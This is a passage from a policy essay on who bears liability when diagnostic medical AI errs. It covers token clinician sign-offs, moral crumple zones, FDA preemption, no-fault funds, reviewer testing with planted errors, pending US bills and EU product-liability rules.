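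Developers may share these doubts about their own products, and a developer with weak evidence has an honest reason to want a doctor to check the results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting results, and 2% were randomized trials. Devices that FDA authorized without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled.

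Researchers could separate this motive from the wish to share blame by checking whether a developer measures how many errors its reviewers catch. A developer that relies on reviewers for safety should want that number, and should redesign the approval screen if it is too low, while one that only wants another defendant has no use for it. FDA's rules do not require developers to publish the number, so outsiders usually cannot tell which motive a developer has.

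### Why some companies accepted liability

IDx sold its retinal program, IDx-DR, for use without a doctor's review and agreed to accept liability for its errors. The model seems to predict that no company would do this. Crootof and colleagues reply that IDx carries malpractice insurance because no doctor reviews the program's results. That is a fair point, but IDx also showed that a company can insure the risk and still sell the product.

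The model doesn't capture this because it leaves out sales. In the invented example, doing without a reviewer costs the developer $3.075 million more than a token sign-off, or about $3.08 per patient. Medicare pays clinics roughly $45 for an autonomous retinal test, so a developer that could reach thousands of clinics with no eye specialist might accept an extra $3 in liability per patient. In a hospital that already has radiologists on duty, removing them from the process might bring in no new customers, and the extra $3 would be a loss. Developers should therefore be most tempted to use token sign-offs where specialists are already available, which is also where most diagnostic AI is sold.

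Doctronic's position is less clear. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said "we will take the risk," according to IT Brief UK. Yet Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported in March that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Doctronic has since updated its terms, according to the state. Nobody can know how much of the risk the company has taken on until a patient makes a claim.

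### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers the best-known theory of how people take the blame for machines. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators wrongly thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the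 trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* still attributed it mainly to human error.

The specialist in the retinal case has more control than those operators did, because the photographs are available and show the disease. If the specialist had plenty of time and never looked, it would be fair to blame them. Elish's idea applies better when a clinic allows only a few seconds per case, or when most specialists would make the same error. She writes that a person can become a crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally," so a developer may benefit without planning to. Her account of Three Mile Island relies largely on press coverage and official reports, which show whom people blamed but not who paid damages.

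Crootof and colleagues argue that as long as the law holds the person involved at the moment of decision liable, designers will want a human there "even if that human has no effective means of affecting the actual decision." They expect this to discourage developers from making programs that diagnose on their own. The decision support exclusion adds to the incentive to include a human, since it depends on what the developer intends the clinician to be able to do. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in automated systems have a "stand-in" role, in which their presence mainly shows that somebody has done something about the risk.

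Tort law protects developers less than this account implies. A patient can argue that the reviewer's carelessness was foreseeable, that a safer approval screen was available or, under *Taylor*, that the developer failed to warn the clinic. These arguments can raise the developer's share of the damages, but only if a patient sues. The incentive Crootof and colleagues describe is therefore strongest for errors that patients rarely discover.

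Crootof and colleagues also discuss a seemingly opposite prediction. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argue that once AI is accurate enough, following it will become the standard of care, and a doctor who overrules it and harms a patient will be liable. Doctors would stay in the process but defer to the AI more and more, and their skills would fade. The result could be the same token sign-off, caused by the reviewer's fear of liability instead of the developer's. In 2023, Crootof and colleagues thought this was some way off. Mock jurors already lean that way, since they judged radiologists most harshly for rejecting a correct AI finding.

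*The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming article described by Bar-Ilan University, objects to rules that require a human without specifying the human's role. It asks whether a physician is really supervising the AI or "merely lending institutional legitimacy to an automated process." Price, one of Crootof's co-authors, has since gone further, arguing that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the long run, he argues, regulators should judge products by how well they work with minimal clinician oversight.

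Under Price's position, patients would lose a reviewer who catches some errors and a defendant that is easier to sue. In the invented example, removing the token reviewer adds 25 injuries. But it also triples the developer's share of the damages, so each injury the company prevents by improving the program saves it $9,000 instead of $3,000. If the company responded by improving the program enough to prevent more than 25 injuries, patients would be safer without the sign-off.

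## Which legal changes would reward real safety instead?

The retinal program's developer gets much the same legal protection whether a specialist studies every photograph or only clicks "approve." A legal change would fix this if it made careful review cheaper for the developer than cursory approval.

The invented cost example, in which real review prevents 225 more injuries than a token sign-off and costs the developer $2 million, offers a rough check. Which option is cheaper for the developer depends on two percentages: the share of injuries that lead to a payment and the developer's share of each payment. Real review is cheaper when their product exceeds about 4.4%. In the example the product is 1.5% (5% × 30%), so the token sign-off is cheaper.

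| Legal change | Developer's cost, token sign-off | Developer's cost, real review |
|---|---|---|
| None | **$1.425 million** | $2.75 million |
| Immunity whenever a professional uses the tool | **$0** | $2 million |
| Preemption only if FDA has examined how well reviewers catch errors | **$1.425 million** | $2 million |
| Strict liability only where no clinician reviews the result | **$1.425 million** | $2.75 million |
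| Developer pays every claim in full, whoever signed off | $4.75 million | **$4.5 million** |
| No-fault fund, flat fee of $5 per patient | **$5 million** | $7 million |
| No-fault fund, fee based on injuries | $9.5 million | **$7 million** |
| Measured review, with the clinic paying $1.4 million of its cost | $1.425 million | **$1.35 million** |

Bold marks the cheaper choice. Different numbers could reverse the close results, so the table is more useful for showing the direction of each change's effect.

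### Preemption for risks FDA examined

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has long argued that preemption should block a claim only if FDA weighed the particular risk behind it. Drug law already works somewhat like this. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court said a drug maker that blames FDA for a missing warning must show that it fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning, and that FDA then said it would reject the warning.

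Suppose the retinal patient claims that the approval screen encouraged specialists to click without looking. Her claim would fail if the developer had given FDA a study counting how many of the program's misses specialists caught with that screen, but could proceed if it had submitted only overall accuracy figures. This would give developers a reason to run such studies.

Immunity is probably too small a reward, though, for a company that patients rarely sue. With real review, the developer in the example faces only $750,000 in liability, so blocking every claim saves it at most that much. Immunity would work better if developers without such evidence also had to pay a larger share of each claim.

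Congress would have to tie protection from tort suits to the risks FDA considered, because *Riegel* protects approved devices whether or not FDA considered the specific risk, and *Lohr* gives most cleared devices no protection. Developers might then submit large numbers of documents that mention every conceivable risk, as the Court feared in *Buckman*. Requiring FDA's own written review to discuss the risk would limit this.

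Courts and regulators can also learn from each other, in what Sharkey (2024) calls a feedback loop in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*. When a technology is new, regulators know too little to write good rules. Lawsuits bring injured people forward and push companies to investigate, and regulators can later turn the findings into uniform requirements. Sharkey wants FDA to shift effort from reviewing products before sale to monitoring them afterward, with product liability filling the gap during the transition.

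Her historical example is fracking, which spread while its risks to groundwater were still uncertain. Thomas Merrill, another law professor, drew a more permissive lesson from the same history, because many of the feared harms never materialized and Europe's caution kept it from using the technology. Neither lesson applies easily to missed diagnoses. Patients rarely discover them, so lawsuits will give FDA little information unless someone looks for the errors.

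### Devices that FDA reviewed quickly

The case for preemption is weakest for the devices FDA has examined least. Congress created the Breakthrough Devices Program in 2016 for devices that promise better treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. Under the program, FDA can relax its expectations for clinical data and let makers finish some studies after the device goes on sale. Johnson (2026) reports in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* that FDA had designated almost 1,200 products as breakthrough devices by August 2025 and authorized at least 160 of them. Of the 120 novel devices FDA authorized in 2024, 42 had the designation.

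Johnson argues that fast review and immunity from lawsuits should not go together, because together they weaken both outside scrutiny and the maker's own caution. The law that created the breakthrough device program does not mention preemption, so a breakthrough device with premarket approval probably gets the usual immunity. Johnson would loosen that immunity. If Congress or the courts kept it, Johnson would want FDA to supervise these devices more closely during and after review.

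The principle is sound, although there is still little evidence of harm. Johnson found at least one recall of the most serious class, for a device involved in at least one nonfatal injury. The reform would affect little diagnostic AI, because few AI products have premarket approval. Where it restored lawsuits, it would return the developer to the situation in the first row of the table, where a token sign-off is cheaper.

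### Strict liability

For years, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses and insure against it, as IDx did.

Limiting strict liability to autonomous products would make a token reviewer more valuable, even though the limit seems fair because no clinician had a chance to catch the error. The developer could avoid the stricter rule by adding a token sign-off. In the example, the cost of having no reviewer would rise from $4.5 million to $5 million, while a token sign-off would still cost $1.425 million.

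A rule that held the developer liable with or without a reviewer would do better, provided that a specialist's carelessness did not reduce what the developer owed. The rule would also have to limit the developer's ability to recover the money from the specialist or the clinic, or the old incentive would return. The drawback is that specialists who pay nothing for their mistakes have less reason to look carefully, and the developer does not employ them.

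Hospitals that build their own AI already come close to this position, since they would owe the developer's share and, as employers, usually the reviewer's too. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. These hospitals have more reason to pay for real review than a company that sells its AI to others.

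Strict liability could also drive useful products off the market. If all 500 injured patients in the version without a reviewer collected $200,000, the cost would be $100 for every person screened, more than twice what Medicare pays for an autonomous retinal test. Many of those people would otherwise get no eye exam, and nobody gets sued when that happens. As a compromise, the developer could be required to pay only when a competent specialist would have seen the disease in the same photographs, which experts could check from the stored images.

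### No-fault compensation

A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without a lawsuit over who was careless. The United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries this way since 1988, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people normally have to apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer.

The tax does not vary with how many people a manufacturer's product injures. A diagnostic AI fund with the same kind of flat fee would fail the test, because real review would cost the developer an extra $2 million and save it nothing. A fee based on injuries would pass. The table is based on a hypothetical fund that replaces lawsuits, pays 20% of injured patients $100,000 each, and bills the developer for the total. Each compensated patient would get half as much as in court, but the share of injured patients who get compensation would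 be four times as large.

Counting injuries is the hard part, because a fund that waited for applications would miss the same patients the courts do. The fund could instead have specialists reread a random sample of the photographs that the program and its reviewer had cleared. This would also find some patients early enough to treat them.

### Measuring the reviewers

Rereading a sample shows how well the program and its reviewer do together. A clinic can test the reviewer alone by planting known errors. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice.

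To test a reviewer, a retinal clinic could add 50 old sets of photographs that show clear disease to the reviewer's caseload, each with a false report of no disease, and remove these planted cases from the records afterward. In the cost example, a token reviewer prevents 5% of injuries and a real one prevents half. If they caught planted errors at the same rates, the token reviewer would find two or three of the 50 and the real one about 25. Fifty cases are enough to tell those two apart, but not to reliably tell a reviewer who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 60%. The clinic would also need to plant correct reports to see how often the reviewer wrongly overrules them.

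Measuring how often reviewers catch the AI's errors could change the incentive without any new liability, because the developer and the clinic could then require real review in their contract and split its cost. If the clinic's side paid $1.4 million and the developer paid $600,000, both would do better than with a token sign-off. But their combined gain would be only $250,000, and expensive testing would use that up.

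FDA may not need Congress to require makers of detection and diagnosis software to report how many planted errors reviewers catch, because the device statute lists postmarket surveillance among the special controls the agency can set. A patient could then bring a parallel claim against a developer that hid bad results. Developers would argue that the same control blocks her other claims about the reviewer, which would reopen the dispute over De Novo devices. The duty would not cover decision support software that falls outside device law.

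Price proposes testing products with minimal clinician oversight. This would show how they perform alone, a useful baseline for judging what a reviewer adds. Price would also have experts check samples of the products' work after sale, according to The Regulatory Review.

### What hospitals and manufacturers told FDA

FDA's discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). Provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on October 19 (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*).

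The American Hospital Association had already commented on monitoring in a December 2025 letter on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other providers (AHA, 2025). According to 24x7, it wanted FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address the lack of money and infrastructure for monitoring.

The FDA can order developers to test and monitor their products, but courts and legislatures decide who compensates an injured patient. Providers have an interest in shifting blame to developers. They are right that a clinic can't easily judge a program's accuracy, but their argument is weaker when it comes to the human reviewer, because the clinic sets the pace of work and the developer may never learn that a specialist had ten seconds per case. A workable duty would require the developer to supply planted test cases and publish the results, and the clinic to run the tests under normal working conditions.

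Manufacturers resisted new monitoring duties in an earlier round of comments. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wrote that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive. But a locked model can still perform worse when a clinic buys a new camera, and the people who review its output can grow careless.

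The strongest industry reply concerns access. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools, discourage investment and put foreign competitors ahead. The Chamber wants FDA to test specific tasks instead of making a general judgment of "competency." It gives no cost figures, but Galasso and Luo's finding that device makers launch fewer products during litigation supports its concern.

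The Chamber also asks FDA to consider both the harm of referring people who don't need care and the harm of failing to refer people who do. A reporting duty should cover both harms, because counting only missed disease would reward a reviewer for referring everybody.

Any such duty would depend partly on companies reporting honestly. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates about generative AI devices. Developers with the worst reviewers would have the least reason to report those reviewers' results, so FDA would need to audit some results itself.

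### Two federal bills and their successors

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors when a "learned professional," such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. In exchange, developers would have to publish information about how they trained and tested the model and the instructions that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about its known failures. They would lose this protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

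Those disclosures would help a careful doctor, but the bill fails the test worse than current law does, because a developer with a token reviewer would owe nothing. A developer whose product worked without a professional would get no protection from liability, which gives developers another reason to add a professional who does very little.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people bring federal claims against developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could apply to some of the licenses developers now use to shift liability to clinics.

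The bill could matter even more for approved devices. Section 360k(a) bars only state requirements, so *Riegel* would not automatically block the bill's federal claim. A maker could still argue that the claim conflicts with the powers Congress gave FDA.

Under the AI LEAD Act, patients would not have to argue that software is a product, so more injuries should lead to payments. A jury could presumably still assign most of the fault to a careless specialist. In the example, real review would become the slightly cheaper option if the share of injuries that led to a payment doubled to 10% and the developer's share of the fault rose to 50%. Neither change alone would make it cheaper.

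Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The closest successor to the AI LEAD Act is the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the proposal as a draft. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The retinal patient is a third party in the ordinary sense because the clinic licensed the program.

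Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have meanwhile introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

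Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that other Senate negotiators have discussed a broader law that would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override state law by itself.

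A federal override of state AI laws could hurt patients even if Congress meant to restrain only state regulators. *Riegel* held that the word "requirement" covers negligence and strict liability, so a ban on state AI "requirements" might block suits that *Lohr* now allows over cleared programs. It could also displace California's AB 316, which stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. Patients would get no compensation from a federal duty that only the commerce secretary could enforce. Congress could avoid most of this harm by expressly preserving personal injury claims.

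### The European Union

European Union law will soon come closer to rewarding real safety. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Patients must show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

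Under the directive, the developer could not pay the retinal patient less even if a specialist had also made a mistake, and no contract could limit what it owed her. If the program's complexity made proof excessively difficult, she could ask the court to presume a defect or a causal link if she showed that it was likely. In the example, the developer's share would rise to 100% and more injuries would lead to payments. But the directive lets countries allow the developer to recover money from the specialist afterward, and where that is easy, a token sign-off could still save the developer money.

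Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. This makes developers partly responsible for designing systems that account for reviewers' weaknesses. However, the article doesn't set a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors, so a developer might try to comply with a warning and an override button. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy, which suggests that a warning would achieve little.

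The two laws could work well together. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. A patient who showed that the approval screen violated Article 14 could use that presumption against the developer.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028. The European Commission has also proposed that most of these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. If that proposal passes, European patients may lose the rule that requires developers to design for automation bias, though they will have a stronger claim against developers than American patients do.
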